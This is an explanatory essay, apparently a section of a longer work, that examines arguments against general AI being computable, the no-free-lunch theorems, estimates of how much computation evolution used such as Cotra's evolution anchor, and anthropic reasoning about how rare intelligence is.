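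The robot still has to find a useful sequence. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman point out that it might bump into the engine block and learn that the block is hard and sharp, but have no reason to connect this with coconuts. The search is therefore difficult but not impossible, and knowledge can narrow it. A robot that had learned from other objects that hard, heavy things break brittle ones would have a reason to try the block. A language model can make the same suggestion, although Roli and his co-authors could object that the model got the idea from human writing.

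Evolution also produces new uses for old parts. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight. Natural selection produced such uses without a list of them, working with DNA built from a fixed set of four bases. A fixed set of building blocks therefore doesn't make new uses impossible.

However, the three authors don't think of evolution as an algorithm. They hold that organisms have an agency that algorithms lack, and that evolution can be open-ended only because of this agency. On this view, evolution's success isn't evidence about what software can do, so the test can't refute their argument. But the argument then depends on organisms doing something that no computation can reproduce.

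Jaeger believes this because living things manufacture themselves, whereas a simulated cell doesn't produce real proteins. But a simulated calculation does give the right answer, and general intelligence as defined here is the ability to perform cognitive tasks. To show that computers can't have it, someone would have to demonstrate a process in living things that affects how well they think and that no computer could approximate, and nobody has done so.

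### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith don't rely on a special power of living things. Rapaport reconstructs the main steps of their argument:

1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
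4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last few steps, and averaging over time or over many cases loses information. In a conversation, for example, what someone says next may depend on a remark from a year ago, and the speakers influence each other as they talk. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that there is no distribution from which to draw adequate training examples for language.

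Rapaport objects to the third premise because a machine can do what a brain does without doing it in the same way. AI researchers generally want a system whose abilities fall within the human range, which is wide. The system doesn't have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement.

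The fourth premise is also doubtful. Landgrebe and Smith survey known mathematics, but to establish the premise they would also have to exclude any mathematics that people might still discover. Rapaport notes that they name only three types of logic that a computer can handle and omit several others, so their surveys may be incomplete. He adds that the complex-systems specialists they cite describe such systems as algorithmic and reject the idea that nobody can understand them.

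Even if nobody could predict what a brain will do, that alone wouldn't prevent someone from building a machine that behaves like one. For example, one simple rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If the rule is applied repeatedly to two starting values that differ by one part in ten billion, the difference roughly doubles at each step, and after about 33 steps the two sequences are unrelated. Nobody could predict such a sequence for long from measurements of its starting value, but a one-line program can produce endless sequences of the same kind. Likewise, a machine can give a sensible answer without being able to predict which answer a particular person would have given. The brain is vastly more complicated than this rule, so the example doesn't show that engineers can imitate it.

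Evolution produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of the brain, so producing intelligence doesn't always require one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution built an actual brain, whereas an engineer has to write software. But engineers don't write a model of the brain when they train a network.

The remaining claim is that no sample of a changing language is good enough to learn from, but children also learn from a limited sample. Landgrebe and Smith say that people manage because they share linguistic abilities and background knowledge, because language limits what a speaker could mean, and because each speaker forms and interprets remarks in light of their own intentions. Whether a network can also learn enough from text is an empirical question, and language models trained on text now hold long conversations on almost any subject.

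### The no-free-lunch theorems

The "no free lunch" theorems are correct, but people often infer too much from them. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, provided they never test the same design twice.

Suppose there are three designs, a, b and c, and each either works or doesn't. That gives eight possible landscapes. A search method that can test two designs will find a working one in six of the eight, whichever two it picks, because both tests fail in the other two. This is true even if the method uses the result of the first test to choose the second.

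A similar theorem applies to learning. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers in some situations and has to guess the answer in a new one. Of all the rules that fit what it has seen, half give the answer yes in the new situation and half give no. Averaged over all these rules, every learner is right half the time, however much data it has. The theorem applies equally to a neural network and to a child learning to recognise dogs.

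But the child does learn to recognise dogs, because some rules occur more often than others in the world. Even a little structure of this kind can make one method better than another. In the example of the three designs, if b always works when a or c does, only five of the eight landscapes are possible. Testing b finds a working design in four of them, while testing a does so in only two.

Almost all possible problems have no structure, so they dominate an average over all problems. If a situation has 100 yes-or-no features, a rule is a list of about 10³⁰ answers, and nearly all such lists have no description much shorter than the list itself. In the physical world, by contrast, objects persist, similar causes tend to have similar effects, and a few laws cover an enormous number of cases. Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function, even though no model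 is best for all of them. The theorems imply that engineers need learners whose inductive bias suits the world, but not that such learners are impossible. General intelligence doesn't require success on every possible problem, and people would also do no better than chance on a random list of answers.

William Dembski and Robert Marks, who support intelligent design, use this kind of reasoning against evolution. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), they measure how much help a search has received. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and a better one with probability q, the better search has log₂(q/p) bits of "active information". One of their examples is a program by Richard Dawkins that evolves a phrase of 28 characters from an alphabet of 27. A random guess has about a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of being right, so a search that is almost certain to find the phrase has about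 133 bits of active information. Dembski and Marks argue that the programmer supplied these bits, since the program scores each attempt by comparing it with the target phrase. They conclude that evolution must also have received information from outside. Marks has likewise argued that an AI program has no creativity beyond what its programmers put into it.

This reasoning counts against evolution as much as against AI, but Dembski and Marks accept that. They deny that natural selection produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", in Chalmers's words, so the example of evolution can't refute them.

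A better reply to Dembski and Marks is that active information measures how much the landscape helps a search, not where that help came from. Biological evolution had no finished phrase to compare organisms with. Its landscape resulted from physics and chemistry, and a small change to a working design often gives another working design. Dembski and Marks treat that landscape as though someone had to select it from all the possible ones, nearly all of which are useless for search. It is fair to ask why the laws of nature are as they are, but engineers don't need to answer that question, because they work under the same laws.

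Another problem with the claim about AI is that programmers aren't the only source of what a program knows. A language model also learns from text by millions of people, much of it on subjects its programmers know nothing about. In Go, the programmers may supply only the rules and a learning method. The rules determine which moves are good, but those moves still have to be worked out, and programs have found some that surprised the best human players.

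## Estimates of how much computation evolution used

Even if machine learning could produce general intelligence in principle, it might need more computation than anyone will ever have. Evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence, so several people have estimated how much computation a computer would need to repeat evolution's search.

The estimates are given in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a calculation is measured in FLOP, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse, and for a run lasting a year the error would be more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds.

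### Simulating every neuron

Shulman and Bostrom start with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because they think the key insights for AI lie in how nervous systems are built. They count neurons rather than animals because a programmer who evolves minds has to run each one to see how well it does, and running them usually takes most of the computation.

The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. Shulman and Bostrom assume each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Human brains add little to the total, because fewer than 10⁷ people were alive at once before agriculture, and together they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

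The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Type of simulation | FLOP per second for each neuron |
|---|---|
| Whole systems of neurons, simplified | 1–10 |
| Single neurons, very simple | 1,000 |
| Single neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million |
| Single neurons divided into many compartments | about 10⁹–10¹⁰ |

A simulation that covers a billion years of evolution in one year has to run a billion times faster than real time. If simulating each of the 10²⁵ neurons in real time takes 1 FLOP per second, the computer has to perform 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ FLOP per second, or 10⁴⁴ if each neuron takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second.

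Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small and would allow each neuron only one operation every 17 minutes. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, the fastest machine would reach about 10³¹ after a century, which is close to the printed lower end but a thousand times below the corrected one. The correction therefore strengthens their conclusion that a century of such progress wouldn't be enough.

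Multiplying by the number of seconds in a year gives totals of about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. This range of ten orders of magnitude is due entirely to uncertainty about how much of a neuron's detail matters.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She defines TAI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as general intelligence, but she uses the human brain as her guide to what TAI would require.

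One of her answers is the evolution anchor, the computation performed by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. She calculates it in three steps:

1. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. About 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and the average one resembled a tiny roundworm.
3. Each worm's nervous system performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, or a little over one for each synapse in *C. elegans*.

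The total is 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Treating every ancestor as a worm affects the estimate less than one might expect. The worms together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, and today's humans, at 10¹⁵ each, perform about 7 × 10²⁴. But for most of evolutionary history there were few or no humans, while the number of tiny animals was probably about the same as it is now.

Cotra's total is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, partly by coincidence. She counts about 30 times fewer neurons in total than they do, at about 300 per worm, but assumes that each uses about 30 FLOP per second instead of one. If she had used the 1,000 FLOP per second of a very simple neuron model, her total would be about 3 × 10⁴² FLOP.

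She considers five other anchors. For three of them, she starts with a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, and extends the trends of 2020 to estimate how much data it would need. These three anchors differ in their horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the network helped.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
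|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 10,000 times what one brain does by the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
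| Evolution | As much as evolution's nervous systems performed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor roughly describes the least computation that would be enough. The weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that training would take more than the evolution anchor. That anchor is therefore a soft upper bound. Cotra thinks 10⁴¹ FLOP would very probably be enough, and that much less would probably work. She could understand someone putting the chance of needing more than 10⁴¹ FLOP at 25%, but not at 50%.

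Ajeya Cotra's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that date is about twenty years too late.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ covers only the computation done by neurons. But neurons respond to what an animal senses, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating an environment for the animals to sense. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected objections to the anchor and quantified each where they could.

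Nuño Sempere, who raised the problem of the missing environment, suggested two existing programs for comparison. The computer recommended for the video game Minecraft can perform about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, so running it for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere had a top speed of 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, so it would perform at most about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP over the same period. Even the larger figure is only four trillionths of 10⁴¹, so adding either one would not noticeably change the estimate.

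These programs are much too small for the job, however. Minecraft draws the surroundings of one player, while Cotra's estimate has 10²¹ animals that need food, rivals and predators. Suppose a simulation uses as much computation for the environment as for the neurons, 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which doubles the total. Spread over the Earth's 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each square metre, so a plot five metres by five would have as much computing power as the Minecraft machine. That might be plenty for large animals, but each worm's share of the environment would be only 10,000 FLOP per second. If every worm needed a Minecraft machine of its own, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

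The amount of computation needed therefore depends on how detailed the world has to be, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to describe the simplest world in which human-level intelligence might evolve. They would have had to decide how finely to model the weather, whether a smaller planet with fewer habitats would do, and which uneventful periods to skip. They gave up partly because the answer would have been a guess about what might be enough, whereas the evolution anchor was meant to rely on what evolution actually took.

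Jennifer Lin pointed out two other computational requirements that had been left out. A simulated brain needs a body to connect it to its surroundings. The search also needs a space of possible designs at least as rich as the one evolution explored, in which the wiring between brain regions can vary and change during an animal's life. Lin thinks the environment could account for a significant share of the total computation, but she gives no figure for it, and she doesn't expect building virtual worlds to hold up progress.

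A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose went much further in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. What changes in evolution is DNA, the post argues, and an animal's neurons affect which DNA survives in the same way as its heart, its gut and the world around it do. Counting neurons makes sense for a child's learning, because the neurons are what learns. For evolution, the post proposes counting molecules:

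1. A person contains about 10²⁸ atoms, and there are about 10¹⁰ people.
2. A factor of 10⁶ covers other life and the environment, which makes 10⁴⁴ atoms.
3. Each atom costs 1 FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds.

The product is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The post gives 10⁷⁰, but Ahuja and Schmidt treat that as a mistake and use 10⁶⁰. They also consider the factor of 10⁶ arbitrary and one operation per atom per second far too low. Molecular simulations usually use time steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so a real simulation of atoms would need at least 10¹⁵ times as much computation.

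The post is right that neurons have no special place in natural selection, but that doesn't mean an engineer has to simulate everything that affected the outcome. A real chess set contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, yet a program can learn to play by keeping track of 32 pieces on 64 squares. Evolution didn't have to simulate physics, and a programmer can leave out any physics that has no bearing on intelligence, though it is hard to know which parts those are. The post concludes that we should be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive, not that its figure makes transformative AI impossible.

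### Starting from sunlight

Ege Erdil proposed a way to avoid counting animals or atoms. Life on Earth runs mostly on energy from the Sun, and physics sets a minimum to the energy needed to erase one bit of information. This minimum, the Landauer limit, is proportional to temperature. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year.
2. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so this energy could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year.
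3. The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than that, which takes off two orders of magnitude.
4. One FLOP probably corresponds to between 100 and 1,000 erasures, which takes off two or three more.
5. Real physical systems are far less efficient than the limit, which takes off four or five.
6. Most of the energy does nothing for evolution, which takes off another two or three.

Erdil estimates about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. The reductions behind this estimate total between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the billion-year figure could be anywhere from 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP.

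Ahuja and Schmidt tried to narrow this down by using the efficiency of a human instead of the Landauer limit. People presumably get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, since much of the sunlight never reaches a living thing. This gave upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, based on the food a person eats, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, based on the energy the brain uses. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses were about 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

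The method Ahuja and Schmidt describe gives totals more than two million times larger than their upper bounds, and they don't explain the difference. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, so a billion years of the Earth's energy budget, 4 × 10³³ joules, would give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Using the whole body's 100 watts instead gives 4 × 10⁴⁶. Applying Erdil's allowance for unused energy to the brain-based figure gives between 2 × 10⁴⁴ and 2 × 10⁴⁵, which is close to his own answer. Ahuja and Schmidt's revision is therefore weak evidence that Cotra's total is about right.

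An energy budget also limits only the computation that living things could have done. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that a computer may need far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight, at human efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra | Nervous systems, treated as those of worms | 10⁴¹ |
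| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | Neurons, at various levels of detail | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Erdil | Sunlight, with reductions from the Landauer limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Atoms, at one operation per second | 10⁶⁰ |

Erdil also considered a correction in case the Earth was unusually lucky, which could add up to six orders of magnitude.

The conversion from biology to FLOP is very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt note that published estimates for the human brain alone range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. They call the conversion "very weird", since nothing in evolution comes in units of floating-point operations.

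### Whether engineers search as well as natural selection

These totals are upper bounds on the computation engineers would need only if engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection did. If their methods were a million times less efficient, 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough, even if evolution used exactly that much.

Engineers with 10⁴¹ FLOP could still do worse than evolution. To copy natural selection, they would also need a suitable starting point, a set of rules by which genes build brains, and a world that rewards intelligence.

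Cotra accepts the premise mainly because training has achieved so much with very little computation. The StarCraft program AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP to train. At her rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second, evolution used that much in a hundredth of a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. The language model GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution at the same rate.

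This is good evidence that training beats natural selection by a huge factor at some things, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. GPT-4 learned from human writing, so its two seconds leave out a large contribution from evolution. Every StarCraft game also has a clear winner, and training's advantage could be much smaller for abilities that are harder to score.

Cotra also mentions two ways to improve on evolution. The size of a natural population depends on how many animals the environment can feed, and is probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Fitness in nature is also noisy, because a well-designed animal may die by accident, but an engineer can set cleaner tests. Shulman and Bostrom add that a test may need far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. Cotra nevertheless left her estimate centred on 10⁴¹ to allow for what she had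 omitted, such as the cells that came before true neurons and the computation needed to simulate the DNA of ancestors with very few neurons.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that Cotra's report puts too little weight on early dates. He reduces the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. This doesn't change the estimate of 10⁴¹, but makes it less relevant to how much computation training will need.

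Cotra describes one way the premise could still be false. Every good design might be surrounded by an astronomical number of bad local solutions, so that gradient descent nearly always gets stuck. She sees no strong reason to expect this, since simple versions of gradient descent have already produced many useful abilities. Lin's point about the space of designs is harder to dismiss. Gradient descent may search a given space far faster than mutation could, but it won't find a generally intelligent design if the space doesn't contain one.

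### Evolved and engineered designs

Another way to test the premise is to compare how well evolution and engineers have solved other problems. Cotra cites a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, which found that engineered things tend to be worse than their natural counterparts. They use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. This is one reason she assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation per second as a brain.

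The research group AI Impacts planned a more systematic study. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists about thirty problems, such as jumping, pumping blood and storing energy. For each, the group wanted to know how long engineers took to match evolution's best design and then to double its performance. The project has no results yet, according to the page, but the group has completed a comparison of flight.

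AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines in two ways. One measure is how far a flyer gets on a given amount of energy. The other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, so that a heavy aircraft gets credit for the weight it carries. These are some of the results, with a range where the inputs were uncertain:

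| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per unit of energy (metres per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

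The first version of the study didn't include the Zephyr. AI Impacts reported at that time that the best animal beat the best machine by a factor of 2 to 8 when the measure included mass, and by 3,000 to 20,000 when it didn't. In *Flights of wonder*, Katja Grace summed this up as "Evolution mostly won". She worked out that a monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, not counting what it gets from the wind.

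Adding the Zephyr in 2022 reversed the first result. The best machine was 50 times better than the best animal when mass counted, and the butterfly's lead on distance alone shrank to a factor of about 200. But the Zephyr's score can't include all the energy it uses. To carry 111.7 kilograms one metre on a joule, an aircraft in level flight would need drag of about a thousandth of its weight, and even the best gliders have drag of about a seventieth of theirs. The score evidently leaves out sunlight collected during the flight, just as the animals' scores leave out energy from the wind. Among the other flyers, the albatross scores between 1.7 and 7.7 times as high as the 747.

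AI Impacts calls this weak evidence because the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimized purely for energy efficiency. It is also limited as evidence for the evolution anchor because it compares finished designs, not the amount of search that produced them. Engineers may find designs much faster than evolution does, even when evolution's designs are better. Based on the average of its high and low scores, the 747-400 is about 15 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer when mass is taken into account. That improvement took less than a century, while birds have been flying for well over a hundred million years.

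Flight also suggests that engineers can reproduce a natural ability without matching nature's efficiency. The Wright brothers flew in a machine far less efficient than an albatross. A machine could likewise have general intelligence while using much more energy than a brain.

### What a very large number implies

Scott Alexander (2022) writes in *Biological Anchors* that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. At that price, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost 10²⁴ dollars, roughly ten billion times the world's annual economic output. A sceptic might conclude that machine learning will never reach general intelligence because nobody could afford the computation.

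That would be a mistake, because the amount of computation one successful method used is not the minimum needed to succeed. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 entries. Someone who reads it from the beginning will look at about 50,000 of them, on average, before finding a particular word. Someone who knows that it is in alphabetical order can open it in the middle, decide which half the word is in, and repeat with that half, which takes at most 17 looks. The 50,000 is a correct estimate for the first method, but it can't be used to estimate how many looks the second needs. The difference in computation between mutation and gradient descent can be far larger, as in the round-bowl example.

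In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made this kind of objection to Cotra's whole approach. He argued that amounts of computation used by different methods aren't comparable, so evolution's total is little help in estimating what AI will need. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise him, taking the algorithms of 2020 and adding computation is like expecting ELIZA to match GPT-3 given enough hardware. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed rules, so a faster computer would only have made it give the same answers sooner. Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space, and predicts that people will have spaceships once they can build ships as big as the Moon. Ships had been growing for centuries, but their size was the wrong measure of progress towards spaceships.

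Yudkowsky expects new methods to make AI arrive sooner and need much less computation. Alexander reports his rough comparison, that the computation needed for training should lie somewhere between the amount used by evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and the amount used in a human childhood, when an intelligent brain learns as much as it can from its experience. Cotra estimates that a childhood takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and that evolution took 10⁴¹. These figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the comparison hardly narrows the estimate for training.

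Lin also thinks general intelligence may require a more efficient approach than deep learning, but she can imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking well over 30 years. Carl Shulman has replied to Yudkowsky that progress in AI software has depended mostly on hardware, because researchers find good algorithms soon after they get computers that can run them. If Shulman is right, it is reasonable to measure computation, but the relevant amount is what present methods need, which may be far less than evolution used.

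Optimists can also misuse the figure, by treating enough computation as sufficient for success. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that, on Cotra's assumptions about cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending, the evolution anchor gives about even odds that transformative AI will be affordable by 2090. Even if someone could pay for 10⁴¹ FLOP, the argument from evolutionary algorithms would still require a suitable environment, a suitable space of designs, and that evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky.

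To show that general intelligence is infeasible, a sceptic would need a lower bound on the computation that any method would require. Evolution can't provide one, because it is only one method. Van Rooij and her co-authors tried to prove one for every method, but their proof failed. Without such a bound, the best evidence about how much computation training requires is how much models improve as engineers use more computation to train larger ones.

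## What the history of life shows about how hard intelligence is to evolve

The evolution anchor counts the computation on only one planet, so it is an upper bound only if one planet is usually enough for intelligence to evolve. If evolution fails to produce intelligence on almost every planet with life, an engineer who copied it would probably fail too and have to start again many times. The optimistic argument assumes that intelligence was not hard to evolve, but the evidence for this has to come from the history of life on Earth, where we already know evolution succeeded.

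### What we can conclude from our own existence

Because of the observation selection effect, intelligent observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves. This would be true in a universe where half of a trillion life-bearing planets produce intelligence, in one of the same size where only one planet does, and in one where only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does.

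Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, but nobody can see the other rooms. You then discover that your room is one of the first ten, and you have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

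Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% are. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

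The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the extra rule that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, which makes the two equally likely.

| | Probability of heads before you see the number | Probability of heads afterwards |
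|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

SIA makes the first universe 500 billion times as likely as the second because it has 500 billion times as many civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biologists had evidence that made the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ case a trillion trillion times as probable as easy intelligence, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve.

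However, SIA points towards intelligence evolving fairly reliably over billions of years, rather than as easily as possible. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and few civilisations would find themselves on such an old planet if intelligence usually evolved quickly.

One objection to SIA is that it nearly settles a question about biology before anyone considers the fossil evidence. It does the same in other subjects. Under SIA, anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that a theory that every planet has a colossal number of copies on "other planes" would be hard to refute, since the copies would outweigh the theory's implausibility. Some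 philosophers accept these consequences, but an argument for AI that depends on them is open to doubt.

Under SSA alone, our existence doesn't help us choose between the two universes, because every civilisation in both evolved. But the selection effect guarantees only the traits that observers need. Suppose we think echolocation is equally likely to exist on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Humans could have evolved without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. We can learn how hard intelligence is to evolve in the same way, by looking for it in animals that aren't our ancestors.

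### Intelligence in other branches of life

Shulman and Bostrom give three examples, with estimates of when each group last shared an ancestor with humans:

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training |
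| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror |

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which was also an ancestor of earthworms, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Complex learning and memory therefore evolved at least twice, once in our lineage and once in the octopus's. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had never evolved these abilities, so the octopus case is good evidence that evolving them from a worm's nervous system doesn't take extraordinary luck.

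The case of birds is less clear, because birds and mammals could have inherited the circuits for intelligence from their common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes new studies that favour separate origins. The studies examined the pallium, the brain region that forms the neocortex in mammals. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* (2025), biologists had assumed that this region contained similar neuron types and equivalent circuits in birds, reptiles and mammals.

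The similarity is only partial. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* summarises recent findings that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other neurons, but that the excitatory neurons of the pallium have diverged. Bastienne Zaremba, who worked on one of the studies, told Quanta Magazine, "You can build the same circuits from different cell types." *Conscious birds* reports that the bird pallium has layers, columns and repeated circuits like those of mammalian cortex, but only in its sensory areas.

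Advanced circuits seem to have evolved separately in birds and mammals, using some of the same parts. That makes it less likely that the mammalian cortex was a lucky one-time event. The evidence would be stronger if both groups had started from scratch, but their common ancestor already had a pallium and inhibitory neurons.

All the animals in the table also inherited neurons. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The shared ancestor may also have had a less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of those lineages already had. In *A Lonely Universe* (Inference, 2022), the astronomer Charles Lineweaver points out that eyes, wings and complex bodies evolved repeatedly, but only among eukaryotes, the organisms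 whose cells have a nucleus. He therefore suspects that they all depend on something eukaryotes share.

Another possibility is that the brains of octopuses and crows can't evolve much further. A chess program beats every human at chess, but its methods don't extend to most other tasks. An animal's brain might have a similar limit that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. Lineweaver takes this as strong evidence that we shouldn't expect human-like intelligence elsewhere, but it is little evidence of how hard the step from clever animals to people was. The first species to reach that level on a planet will usually ask how hard intelligence is to evolve long before a second has had time to evolve. It may also prevent a second from evolving. Humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user, and researchers still debate whether our ancestors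 drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Convergent evolution provides evidence about the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals, but we need another kind of evidence for the path from clever animals to people.

### How improbable steps space themselves in time

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear was similar to the Sun's lifetime. He saw no reason for the two to be connected, since the first depends on biology and the second on the physics of stars. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took much longer, most planets would become uninhabitable first, and on the few where it did evolve, it would have to appear before then. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, so most planets never produce it.

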